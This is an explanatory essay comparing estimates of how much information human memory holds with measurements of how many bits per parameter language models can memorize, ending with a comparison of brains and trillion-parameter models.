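Landauer returned to the question in a 2002 conference talk. Westbury (2015), who heard the talk, recalls in the blog post *On Counting Wisps* that the new estimate for word knowledge alone was 4 × 10^8 bits, or 50 megabytes. This is 40 times Landauer's earlier order-of-magnitude estimate for language, probably because it included much more about what words mean. Westbury thought even this was implausibly low, but he offered no calculation against it and couldn't remember how Landauer had reached the estimate.

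The agreement among Landauer's approaches is weaker evidence than it seems, because the totals with and without forgetting both start from the same rate of intake. An error in that rate would affect both totals in the same way. Vocabulary is a more independent check, but it covers only a small part of the total.

### What the tests left out

Merkle noted that Landauer hadn't measured how many bits it takes to learn to ride a bicycle. Landauer also didn't measure other motor skills, such as typing or playing the violin, which people practise for years. These skills show in how people move, so multiple-choice questions can't detect them. The estimate also excludes working memory, the information a person holds in mind at any moment. This probably makes little difference, since working memory is tiny compared with what people keep for years.

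Perceptual learning is a more serious omission. In the calculation for photographs, memory turns each picture into a 13.5-bit code and must produce the same code when the picture appears again. This requires a visual system that can recognise objects and ignore small changes, such as a different viewing distance. People learn part of this ability, but the calculation doesn't count the information they store in doing so. Similarly, a library catalogue number of a few digits can identify any book in the building, but it doesn't contain the book's text or the skill needed to understand it.

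The estimate also leaves out knowledge that nobody thought to test, and knowledge that affects behaviour without producing a correct answer to any question. Someone may have learned to distrust a certain tone of voice, for example, without being able to say so. Including such knowledge would increase the total by an unknown amount.

Landauer deliberately left out inborn structure because he was estimating only the information people gain from experience, but that structure matters to anyone asking about everything a brain needs to work. Smith's figure of 5.8 × 10^9 bits for human DNA is nearly six times Landauer's total. DNA also specifies the rest of the body, so the part that concerns the brain must be smaller, but it could still be comparable to what a person learns in a lifetime.

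### The 1988 exchange

In 1988, *Cognitive Science*, which had published Landauer's estimate, printed a critique by L. Hunter, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities*. Landauer (1988) replied in the same issue with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. Hunter's title treats the number as an estimate of what the mind is capable of, whereas Landauer's describes it as an estimate only of what people actually remember.

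Landauer's calculation supports the narrower description. It multiplies a rate by a length of time, so the total is higher for someone who lives to 100 than for someone who dies at 70, and the formula sets no maximum. A limit on capacity would show up differently, for example if people could add new memories only by losing old ones.

Nobody has found such a limit by testing people. Mollica and Piantadosi knew of no upper bound on the number of words a person could learn. Dudai (1997), in *How Big Is Human-Memory, or on Being Just Useful Enough*, wrote that science had so far given "only a very partial answer" to how much people remember. Westbury rejects the argument, made by some people, that memory is practically unlimited because there always seems to be room for more. By that reasoning, a computer's hard disk would be unlimited too, since its owner can always make room by overwriting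 old files. The brain may also overwrite old memories, and people might not notice the loss.

Later accounts have not always distinguished what people have kept in memory from what they could keep. Mollica and Piantadosi, for example, summarise Landauer's result as the "functional capacity" of memory. As a measure of what people have kept, 10^9 bits is compatible with the much larger totals from synapse counts, but it doesn't explain why the brain has so much more hardware than it seems to need.

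### Why the brain might need spare hardware

An old count of about 10^13 synapses in the cortex, at one bit each, gives 10,000 bits of hardware for every bit that Landauer estimated a person has learned. He speculated that this surplus makes human recall flexible and creative. A surplus remains if one uses retrievable capacity instead. The models of recall suggest roughly 0.1 to 10 terabytes, which is 800 to 80,000 times his estimate.

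A telephone directory shows how extra space can make information easier to find. If the directory lists people by name, finding someone's number is quick, but finding out who lives in a particular street means reading the whole book. A second copy sorted by street solves this. The two copies use twice as much paper but contain no more information than one.

People can recall a friend from almost any detail, such as a job, a voice, a town or a mutual acquaintance, and often from a combination of details they have never used before. If a memory has ten details, any of 1,023 combinations (2^10 − 1) could serve as a cue. Storing a separate entry for each combination would make recall immediate from any of them, but would take about 1,000 times as much space as the memory itself. With 10,000 bits of hardware for each learned bit, the brain could have room for this.

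Landauer (1975) had earlier proposed a model of memory in which experiences are stored at many locations without any organisation. He asked whether important features of human memory might come from essentially random processes. A store with no order would normally be slow to search, but if it had room for copies of each memory in many places, a search could start anywhere and soon find one.

Flexible recall is also possible without copies. With few patterns stored, the network of six neurons could complete ABC from any two of its members, without a separate entry for each cue. Such networks still need spare hardware to keep their patterns from interfering. Much of the brain's hardware may not store facts at all, because the brain also has to see, move and regulate the body.

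If Landauer was right about the surplus, the size of learned content is a poor guide to the hardware that human-like memory requires. A 125-megabyte store could hold everything in Landauer's total and still be much worse than a person at finding the right fact from an unexpected cue. Merkle, however, concluded from the same estimate that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than already existed in 1988.

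## Later measurements from pictures, language and behaviour

Landauer's method assigns the same number of bits whether a viewer remembers a kitchen in detail or only that the picture showed one. Later researchers tested memory for detail, added up what a speaker has to know about English, and measured how fast information passes through human behaviour.

### Remembering which teacup

In *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (2008), Brady, Konkle and colleagues showed 14 adults pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each and told them to remember every detail. The session took five and a half hours. Ten minutes later, the participants saw pairs of pictures and chose the picture they had seen before from each pair.

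In 100 of the pairs, the new picture showed a different kind of object, and the participants chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time. In another 100 it showed a similar object of the same kind, such as a second teacup, and they were correct 87.6 per cent of the time. In the last 100 it showed the same object in another state or pose, such as a door that was open instead of closed, and they were correct 87.2 per cent of the time. The participants didn't know in advance which objects would be tested or what the alternatives would be, so they couldn't prepare by memorising one useful detail.

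They also had to press a key during the session whenever a picture came up again. They noticed about 80 per cent of the repeats even when 1,023 other pictures had come in between. They pressed the key for only 1.3 per cent of new pictures, so a tendency to call pictures familiar cannot explain their success.

To convert the scores into bits, Brady and colleagues started from Landauer's random codes. If people have seen n pictures and choose correctly in a proportion p of pairs, the code length is

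b = −log₂[1 − (2p − 1)^(1/n)]

For 2,500 pictures and 92 per cent accuracy, this gives 13.8 bits per object, which identify its kind. They then added bits for the details. If a viewer stores two bits about which teucup she saw, enough to separate four types, another teacup will match by chance a quarter of the time. She will guess wrong in half of those cases, so she makes 12.5 per cent errors, about as many as the participants made. By the same reasoning, the state of the object takes two more bits. Each object therefore needs 17.8 bits, and all 2,500 need 44,500 bits, or 5.6 kilobytes.

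The paper also expresses the result as an increase from about 14,000 to 228,000 unique codes, "an order of magnitude". These are the numbers of different codes that 13.8 and 17.8 bits allow (2^13.8 and 2^17.8), so the increase in bits is only 29 per cent.

Brady and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound, because new kinds of questions could reveal more stored detail. Asking which way the teacup faced, for example, might have added a few bits. But they warn against adding up the bits from a thousand questions, since someone who remembers that a door was open probably also knows something about its orientation. If an object's state and its exact identity shared half of their information, the total would fall to 16.8 bits.

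The number and difficulty of the questions also limit the answer. Someone who makes one mistake in 100 pairs gets 5.6 bits for that kind of detail, and someone who makes none gets an infinite number, so the test cannot measure memory much better than this. Most of the studied objects were also the only ones of their kind, which made the details easy to keep apart. *Conceptual Distinctiveness Supports Detailed Visual Long-Term Memory for Real-World Objects*, by Konkle, Brady and colleagues, describes a later experiment in which people saw 2,800 pictures, with up to 16 objects of the same kind. They could pick out the object they had seen 82 per cent of the time. By Landauer's formula, with n = 16 and p = 0.82, this takes 5.2 bits per object instead of two. People probably didn't remember each object better in the second experiment, but the formula returned a larger number because the test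 was harder.

The 13.8 bits for the kind of object are less secure as a lower bound. A checklist of possible codes, like the one that could replace separate codes in Standing's experiment, would need only about 5.7 bits per picture for the same score. Adding the four bits of detail gives a total of about 10 bits with the checklist, or 17.8 with the original figure. Since a new picture appeared every 3.8 seconds, people stored between 2.6 and 4.7 bits per second, somewhat above Landauer's rate of two bits per second.

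### What an English speaker has learned

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much information a person must learn to speak English. For each part of the language, they measured learned information as the difference in uncertainty between a child who knows nothing about it and an adult. Their best guess for the total is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes, with bounds of 0.8 and 40.8 million bits.

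| Part of the language | Lower bound (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Sounds of each word | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Word frequency | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

Mollica and Piantadosi counted 50 speech sounds at 15 bits each. They assumed a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms, and allowed 10 bits for the sounds of each. They had calculated 16 bits per word, but used a lower figure because they expected that taking more of the preceding sounds into account would reduce their result.

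For word frequency, Mollica and Piantadosi asked 251 people online which of two words was more common, and 76.6 per cent of the answers were right. They concluded that people sort words into about four levels of frequency, which takes two bits per word. They assumed that people always answer wrongly when two words are on the same level, but someone who guessed would be right half the time. Correcting for this gives about two levels, or one bit per word, and removes about 40,000 bits, or 0.3 per cent of the total.

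Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that syntax, the rules for combining words into sentences, takes only 697 bits. They assumed that an adult can work out how the words of any sentence group together. In "Bill met John", for instance, "met" belongs with "John", while in "Jill's sister cried" the first two words belong together. A three-word sentence has two possible groupings, so choosing the right one takes one bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, so choosing the right one takes about 14 bits. They added up the bits for 111 sentences from a syntax textbook, treating each as an example of a separate structure.

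This method counts only the groupings, not the information needed to label a phrase as a noun phrase or a verb phrase, or to know that a verb must agree with its subject. The true figure could therefore be much higher, but even a figure a hundred times as large would add less than 1 per cent to the total.

### The size of a word's meaning

Almost all of the total comes from word meanings, for which Mollica and Piantadosi say there is no accepted theory. They treat possible meanings as points in a space with many dimensions. Before someone learns the word "accordion", its meaning could be anywhere in this space. Learning the word narrows the possibilities to a small region, though she may still be unsure whether it also covers concertinas. The smaller this region is compared with the whole space, the more information she has learned.

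To measure the sizes, they took 10,000 nouns from WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, and compared each word's distance from its near neighbours with its distance from far ones. This gave 0.5 to 2 bits per dimension. Earlier research on statistical models of word similarity had used 100 to 500 dimensions, and they chose 300, following a 1997 paper by Landauer and Susan Dumais:

40,000 words × 300 dimensions × 1 bit = 12 million bits

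The next table repeats the multiplication with the other values they considered plausible, in millions of bits.

| Dimensions | 0.5 bits each | 1 bit each | 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 300 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 500 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

The largest entry is 20 times the smallest, and everything else in the language adds only about half a million bits. The number of dimensions changes the total fivefold, and that number comes from computer models that reproduce people's judgements about words, not from a measurement of what people store. The calculation also assumes that the dimensions are all independent and that people learn every word with the same precision on each one. If knowing that an accordion is a musical instrument already determines its position on many of the dimensions, the true figure is lower.

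An error in the formula, by contrast, makes the estimates too low. Narrowing a range of possibilities to half its width takes one bit, but the formula that Mollica and Piantadosi used for many dimensions gives half a bit, because it uses the standard deviation where the usual formula uses its square. Correcting this would double every entry in the table and raise the best guess for the whole language to about 24 million bits.

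Mollica and Piantadosi's lower bound does not use dimensions. It assumes that children are born with 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with which concept. There are 40,000! ways to pair them, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 553,809, which gives about 14 bits per word. They thought this total surprisingly close to their best guess, although it is 22 times smaller. If the concepts are not innate, children need more information, because learning what an accordion is takes more than learning its name.

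They also left out some kinds of knowledge they couldn't yet quantify, such as how to recognise accents, use intonation, or tell what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Still, 1.5 megabytes is a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate for the parts they included. It implies that children learn about 1,900 bits a day for 18 years.

### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated that people use about 10 bits of information per second when they act. At that rate, a child could take in a day's 1,900 bits of language in just over three minutes.

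Their main example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute. They counted five characters per word and used Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit per character:

2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

Meister put it another way in an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. A typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and choosing one of them takes 10 bits. That rate is for a very good typist. The New York Times (2024) reported that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 words per minute, which would be about four bits per second.

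Finger speed might limit typing, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate seeing from moving. Tommy Cherry, a champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded, inspected a cube for 5.5 seconds before he solved it. A cube has 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits, and he took in about 12 bits per second. A memory champion who studied a shuffled pack of cards for 12.74 seconds and recalled the order five minutes later took in about 18 bits per second. The record for memorising binary digits in five minutes is equivalent to about 5 bits per second.

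Some of their other figures are higher, at 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects in half a second. They also cite a study of 17 languages that found 39 bits per second for speech. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) compares this with an estimate of about 13. The figure of 39 measures the sounds, while the figure of 13 measures the words, which are easier to predict from what came before. The estimate of about 10 bits per second is therefore correct only to within a factor of about five.

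The senses take in far more information than behaviour expresses. One cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 × 10^9. Zheng and Meister round this to 10^9 and divide it by the 10 bits per second of human behaviour. They consider the resulting ratio of 100 million perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. The ratio is ten times smaller if the input is measured at the optic nerve, whose million fibres, firing 50 times per second at two bits per pulse, carry at most 10^8 bits per second.

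A century has 3.2 × 10^9 seconds. Someone who took in 10 bits every second, without ever sleeping or forgetting, would gather 3.2 × 10^10 bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister describe this as the pace of a champion at memorising cards, but the champion's rate was 18 bits per second, which would give 7 gigabytes. Both figures are upper limits, not estimates of what anyone remembers. Landauer's rate of two bits per waking second gives about 0.4 gigabytes over 70 years.

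### Objections about walking and unconscious learning

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them, he said, would give "a vastly higher bit rate". For conscious tasks, he found the argument "pretty airtight". In 2025 he and J. A. Pruszynski published *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* in *Nature Neuroscience*. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate in fibroblasts* (Cook, 2026) cites their paper as an example of how Zheng and Meister's claim upset people.

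Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, offers a rough idea of how much higher the rate might be. It divides the body into 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each and records the positions ten times per second:

14 joint groups × log₂ 10 bits × 10 times per second = 465 bits per second

This treats every position as equally likely at every moment, like counting 4.7 bits for each letter of English. A bent knee will almost certainly be at nearly the same angle a tenth of a second later, so these 14 groups actually carry less information. On the other hand, the body can move in more than 200 independent ways, many of them in steps of less than a degree.

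Zheng and Meister had partly answered this objection. The information in a movement increases without limit with finer measurement, so they count only differences that matter to a task. A typist who strikes a key in 91 milliseconds instead of 92 produces the same text. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains the low rate in a similar way. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube requires precise control of the fingers and constant correction by touch, but all of it serves a single choice. Jiang adds that the low rate doesn't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain, which nobody has measured.

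This answer works for typing but is less convincing for walking. Staying upright is also a task at which a person clearly succeeds or fails, and small ankle corrections affect the outcome. Zheng and Meister cite experiments in which people moved their forearms rapidly between targets and reached 10 to 12 bits per second. They also analysed the turning of a tethered fly and got 0.62 bits per second, about a hundredth of what one neuron in its visual system transmits. But neither experiment involved balancing a whole body, and they acknowledge that the fly could turn in only one dimension.

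People might learn unconsciously from the mass of detail reaching their senses. This possibility matters more for storage. In response, Zheng and Meister cite an experiment on kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines at orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself. Even if they learned the new range perfectly, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. Zheng and Meister argue that other regularities in natural scenes are equally simple and are the same everywhere in the visual field, so the brain needs to learn them only once.

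The kitten experiments show that a large change in wiring can reflect very little information, but not that this is true of all unconscious learning. Learning the look of many kinds of face, fabric or tree requires more information than a few overall statistics. Zheng and Meister concede that unconscious stimuli could shape synapses without passing through the 10-bit channel, but say nobody has proposed a convincing mechanism. They do not seem to have published a separate reply to the 2025 article.

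Filling 50 terabytes over 70 years of waking life would mean keeping about 270,000 bits every second. That is 27,000 times the rate of behaviour but less than 0.03 per cent of the 10^9 bits per second that reach the senses. If even a small part of the unused input left lasting traces, the 4-gigabyte limit would be far too low. Keeping all of Paradromics' 465 bits per second for moving the body would add only 85 gigabytes over 70 years, far less than 50 terabytes.

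### Bits a person can show and bits the brain uses

Zheng and Meister add the information in the genome to what a person takes in over a century and get about 5 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth of the 50 terabytes they calculate for the synapses. They conclude that the brain has plenty of room for inefficient storage, such as keeping many copies of the same thing. Cook infers from the same numbers that the brain must interleave its memories on a massive scale, as a hologram does with images, but the gap between intake and capacity would be the same if each memory had its own few synapses and the brain used the rest for seeing and moving.

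Even for the objects in Brady and colleagues' experiment, the 17.8 bits are only enough to tell a studied object from others, not to describe it. Brady and colleagues point out that Landauer's model would give the same code length to people who remembered 80 per cent of 100 landscapes and people who remembered 80 per cent of 100 coloured letters. Like Landauer's total, the 17.8 bits leave out the visual knowledge needed to recognise a teacup at all.

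The same applies to language. At the 0.138 bits per connection of Hopfield's network, storing 12.5 million bits (about 1.5 megabytes) would take about 90 million synapses, roughly the number in 1.2 cubic millimetres of brain if synapses are evenly spread. The areas of cortex that people use for language are thousands of times larger. But these areas also pick words out of a stream of sound, plan sentences, and find a word within a fraction of a second from its meaning or from a rhyme, and the 1.5 megabytes don't include what the brain needs to do any of this.

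## Language models as a store whose contents can be measured

Researchers can give a language model a known amount of information and measure how much of it stays, which nobody can do with a brain. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. It does this with a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. The parameters start out random. During training, a computer feeds the network text and repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the correct next piece more likely.

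A language model's raw capacity is its number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. Eight billion parameters at 32 bits each take up 32 gigabytes. But the parameters may hold much less information than that about the model's training text.

### Memorizing random text

A count of memorized bits must exclude what a model can infer. A model that completes a sum correctly may have learned to add without having seen that sum. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) ruled out such generalization by training models on random text, where no sequence helps to predict another.

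Language models handle text in units called tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The researchers drew each token at random from a list of 2,048, so each carried log₂ 2,048, or 11 bits, and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704 bits. A model that has memorized nothing gives the right token a probability of 1/2,048, so identifying the token still takes 11 bits. If the model gives the right token a probability of 1/32, identifying it takes only 5 bits, so the model must have memorized the other 6. Adding up the memorized bits over the whole data set gives the total the model has memorized.

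Morris and colleagues trained models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, using the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The models memorized small data sets completely. With larger ones, the amount memorized stopped rising at a level nearly proportional to the number of parameters, about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters memorized at most 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. A caption in the paper gives this model's capacity as 23.9 MB, but the unit should be megabits, because its parameters, at 16 bits each, can hold only 13.7 megabytes.

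The researchers stored each parameter in 16 bits, then repeated the experiment with 32. Doubling the raw capacity raised the average amount memorized only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, or 9 per cent. The models used 22 per cent of their raw capacity at 16 bits and 12 per cent at 32. Much of a language model's raw capacity therefore depends on the number format its engineers chose, just as the notebook's depended on whether we counted letters or printer's dots.

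The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is an average. At 16-bit precision, individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9, depending on their size and shape. Training doesn't always find the best possible parameters, so the true limit could be higher. The models were also much smaller than commercial ones, and Morris and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for other designs or kinds of data.

### When the store is full

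Once a model trained on random text reaches its capacity, training it on more sequences doesn't change the total amount it memorizes, so it memorizes less about each one. Passages of ordinary text, unlike random sequences, have a lot in common, so a model can also learn general knowledge of language from them. To separate this knowledge from memorized details, Morris and colleagues compared each model with a larger one trained on far more text. They counted a model as having memorized something about a passage only if it predicted the passage better than the larger model did.

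By this measure, memorization of web text rose as the data set grew, then fell once the data exceeded the model's capacity. Predictions of new text got worse as the data approached capacity and improved rapidly once the data exceeded it. This may be because a model with no room left to store passages separately has to rely on patterns they share, which also help it predict new text. The fall in memorization doesn't mean the parameters held less information, since the patterns take up space too.

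Models memorized details mainly in text that general patterns did not help them predict. In a model with 20 million parameters that had trained past its capacity on mostly English text, nearly all of the most memorized passages contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token.

Commercial models train on far more text than they can memorize. Morris and colleagues mention a model from Meta's Llama 3 family with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. That is too little to store a copy of its training text, though the model may contain exact copies of a few passages.

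### Facts instead of random text

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of factual knowledge a model can hold. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random sex, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. These details take 47.6 bits per person. In a set of 10 million people, learning which names belong to it adds about 4 bits per person.

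The researchers turned the details into short biographies with varied wording. They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters until each fact had appeared 1,000 times. The best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models that had to store no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned almost everything. After some further training on questions and answers, they could give a person's birthday when asked, so the knowledge wasn't tied to the original sentences.

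Allen-Zhu and Li then reduced the number of bits used to store each parameter in trained models. Going from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect on capacity, even in models that were already full, but 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. An 8-bit model therefore used about a quarter of its raw capacity for facts.

Capacity also depends on how often each fact appears in training. It fell to about one bit per parameter when facts appeared 100 times instead of 1,000. When seven-eighths of the training text contained nothing useful, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell another twentyfold. Putting a marker at the start of every useful passage reduced that loss to a factor of two. Real training text is uneven in quality and repeats some facts far more than others, so a model trained on it may store much less than 2 bits of fact per parameter.

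Morris and colleagues' higher figure of 3.6 bits per parameter may partly reflect more repetition in training. Their training runs were long enough to show each of 36,000 sequences about 57,000 times, but Allen-Zhu and Li doubted that training beyond 1,000 appearances would add much. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure may also be lower because their models had to learn English sentences as well, while Morris and colleagues used random tokens. Nobody has tested both kinds of data under the same conditions, so 2 to 4 bits per parameter is a reasonable range for a well-trained model.

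Allen-Zhu and Li calculated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They put those sources at 20.5 billion words, so the claim assumes less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. At Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter, the text would carry about 90 billion bits, so the claim holds only if most of that information is wording rather than fact.

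### From facts known to number of parameters

If each parameter can hold only a few bits, a model that knows many unrelated facts must have many parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this relationship to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models. Bojie Li, of Pine AI, wrote 1,400 questions that a model could not answer by reasoning alone, such as the founding year of an obscure museum or the field of a little-known computer scientist. After he removed ambiguous questions, 1,311 remained, in seven levels of difficulty.

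Li put the questions to 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The average score across the seven levels rose by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters:

score = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + constant

Size accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in scores. To estimate the size of a secret model, Li solved the formula for the number of parameters. Small errors in the score cause large errors in the estimated size, since one percentage point changes the estimate by about 16 per cent and five points double it.

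To check the method, Li left out each of the 93 models in turn and predicted its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of two. His 90 per cent intervals extend by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction.

| Model | Score | Estimated parameters (trillions) | 90 per cent interval (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 83.4% | 5.3 | 1.7 to 17.1 |
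| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 | 1.5 to 15.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 | 1.1 to 11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 | 0.9 to 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 | 0.07 to 0.75 |

The real uncertainty is larger. The fitted line included only two sizes above a trillion parameters, so the highest estimates are extrapolations. Refusing to answer also counts the same as not knowing the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than its predecessors, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals rather than to a smaller model.

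The scoring rules matter even more. Li's first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran his code and found that it raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said that wrong answers cost points and that a model could score below zero on a level. This helped small models most, because they guess wrongly more often, so it flattened the line and exaggerated the sizes of the best models. Correcting this and removing 131 ambiguous or incorrect questions reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, with an interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC didn't trust their own figure either, and presented it to show how sensitive the method is.

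Li replied that he and his AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days without any review. When he tested different scoring choices, his estimate of GPT-5.5's size ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and he conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. The estimates in the table come from the revised version, which drops the penalty for wrong answers. The table gives a rough idea of which models know more, but it is a poor guide to their sizes.

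Li also found that between 2023 and 2026, models of a given size got much better at reasoning tests but no better at recalling obscure facts. This finding held up in every test that Sturb and LawrenceC ran. The number of parameters in a model therefore limits how many facts it can store more tightly than how well it can reason.

The same inference fails for a person. Landauer's estimate of 10^9 bits would fit into about 280 million parameters at 3.6 bits each, but the brain has some 360,000 times as many synapses. The amount a person knows sets only a minimum for the size of the store, and the store itself can be far larger if it is nearly empty or mostly used for other things.

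### A trillion parameters beside a brain

Several current language models probably have about 10^12 parameters or more. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 10^12 parameters occupies 2 terabytes. If the result from Morris and colleagues' small models holds at this size, the model can memorize about 3.6 × 10^12 bits, or 450 gigabytes. This is 3,600 times Landauer's estimate of what a person has learned, but about 1/130 of what 10^14 synapses could hold at 4.7 bits each.

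The table compares quantities of the same kind, but the two ratios do not. The ratio of 3,600 compares what a model could memorize with what a person has actually learned, and the ratio of 130 compares the same model figure with the brain's raw capacity.

| Quantity | Model with 10^12 parameters | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capacity | 2 terabytes at 16 bits each | 59 terabytes at 4.7 bits per synapse |
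| Retrievable capacity | 250 to 450 gigabytes | roughly 0.1 to 10 terabytes, from models of recall |
| Learned content | unmeasured, at most about 450 gigabytes | about 125 megabytes, from Landauer |

The brain's raw capacity is about 30 times the model's. The model's retrievable capacity falls within the range of estimates for the brain, which is too wide to show which is larger. Learned content is the only measure on which the model might be ahead by a factor of thousands, but nobody has measured it for a model the way Landauer did for people.

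The comparison of raw capacity also depends on the number format. In his essay *Thoughts on Thinking*, the investment commentator Heffernan assigns 32 bits to each of 10^14 synapses and gets 400 terabytes, which he treats as a minimum. That is nearly seven times the total at 4.7 bits per synapse, a figure he also cites. The extra bits would describe differences in strength that the synapses don't reliably have.

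### Whether a parameter corresponds to a synapse

Most parameters in a neural network set how strongly one artificial neuron affects another, as a synapse does between real neurons. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hopfield, made this comparison in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), describing neural networks as a simulation of the brain, with "pretend neurons" and "pretend connections" whose strengths change as the network learns.

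A parameter and a synapse are not equivalent as storage. A parameter has one exact value, which the computer reads the same way every time, while a synapse in the hippocampus often fails to pass on a signal. At 3.6 bits, one parameter can hold as much retrievable information as 26 connections in Hopfield's network, where each connection accounts for 0.138 bits.

A computer can also reuse parameters. A language model applies the same ones to every token in a passage, so it can learn a rule of grammar once and use it everywhere. A synapse connects only two cells. If the brain needs the same skill in several places at once, such as recognising an edge in different parts of the visual field, it may need a separate set of synapses for each.

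Other differences favour the synapse. Its strength can change while the brain is using it, and its internal chemistry can keep a record of past changes that its present strength doesn't show. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after training. Counting one parameter as one synapse is therefore a convention, and the right ratio could be well above or below one, depending on whether the comparison is of storage or computation.

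### Hinton's argument about knowledge and connections

In a 2023 interview with CBS News, Hinton said that the biggest chatbots then had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot knows far more than a person. He said this suggested that the chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections", as quoted by Digital Scholarship. In an interview broadcast by OPB, he said that systems like ChatGPT have thousands of times more basic common-sense knowledge than any human.

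A chatbot's advantage over a person is hard to dispute for facts that can be written down. The best models answered more than 80 per cent of Li's questions, and no person could know so many obscure founding dates and researchers. It is much less clear whether chatbots have this advantage because they learn in a better way.

One reply is that the brain uses most of its connections for things a chatbot doesn't do, such as seeing, balancing and moving the hands. If only one synapse in a hundred stored facts, a person would have 10^12 synapses for facts, the same as the number of connections in Hinton's chatbot, but the chatbot would still know more.

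Another reply is that a real neuron computes more than an artificial one, which typically adds up its inputs and applies a simple function to the total. If each branch of a real neuron processes its own inputs, as Poirazi, Brannon and Mel's modelling suggested, counting connections understates the brain's computing power. But this makes the puzzle harder, because the brain would have even more computing power and still know fewer facts than a language model. The reply helps only if the extra power serves perception and movement rather than storage.

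The most convincing reply is that language models train on far more text than a person could take in. Someone who heard or read three words every waking second for 70 years would take in about 4.4 billion words. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 2,000 times as much text. A person knows less partly because a lifetime is too short to read that much.

The same shortage of input explains why the brain seems to store so little in each synapse. Landauer's total works out to 0.00001 bits per synapse, against up to 3.6 bits per parameter in a language model. Even Zheng and Meister's upper limit of just under 4 gigabytes for a century works out to only 0.0003 bits per synapse. No learning rule could store more than the brain receives, so the low figure is weak evidence that the brain learns badly. It would be stronger evidence if people also learn from much of the sensory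 input that Zheng and Meister's limit leaves out.

Hinton's argument also concerns knowledge per connection, which is different from knowledge per example. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to be trained on each fact about 1,000 times to reach 2 bits per parameter, whereas people in Standing's experiment recognised most of the photographs after seeing each one once. The two results are not directly comparable, because recognising a photograph is easier than stating a fact, and a model with spare capacity may need fewer repetitions. Still, they suggest that the brain, which has many connections and few examples, faces a different problem from a language model, which has to fit a vast amount of text into relatively few parameters.

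## Forecasts that took brain storage as a target for machines

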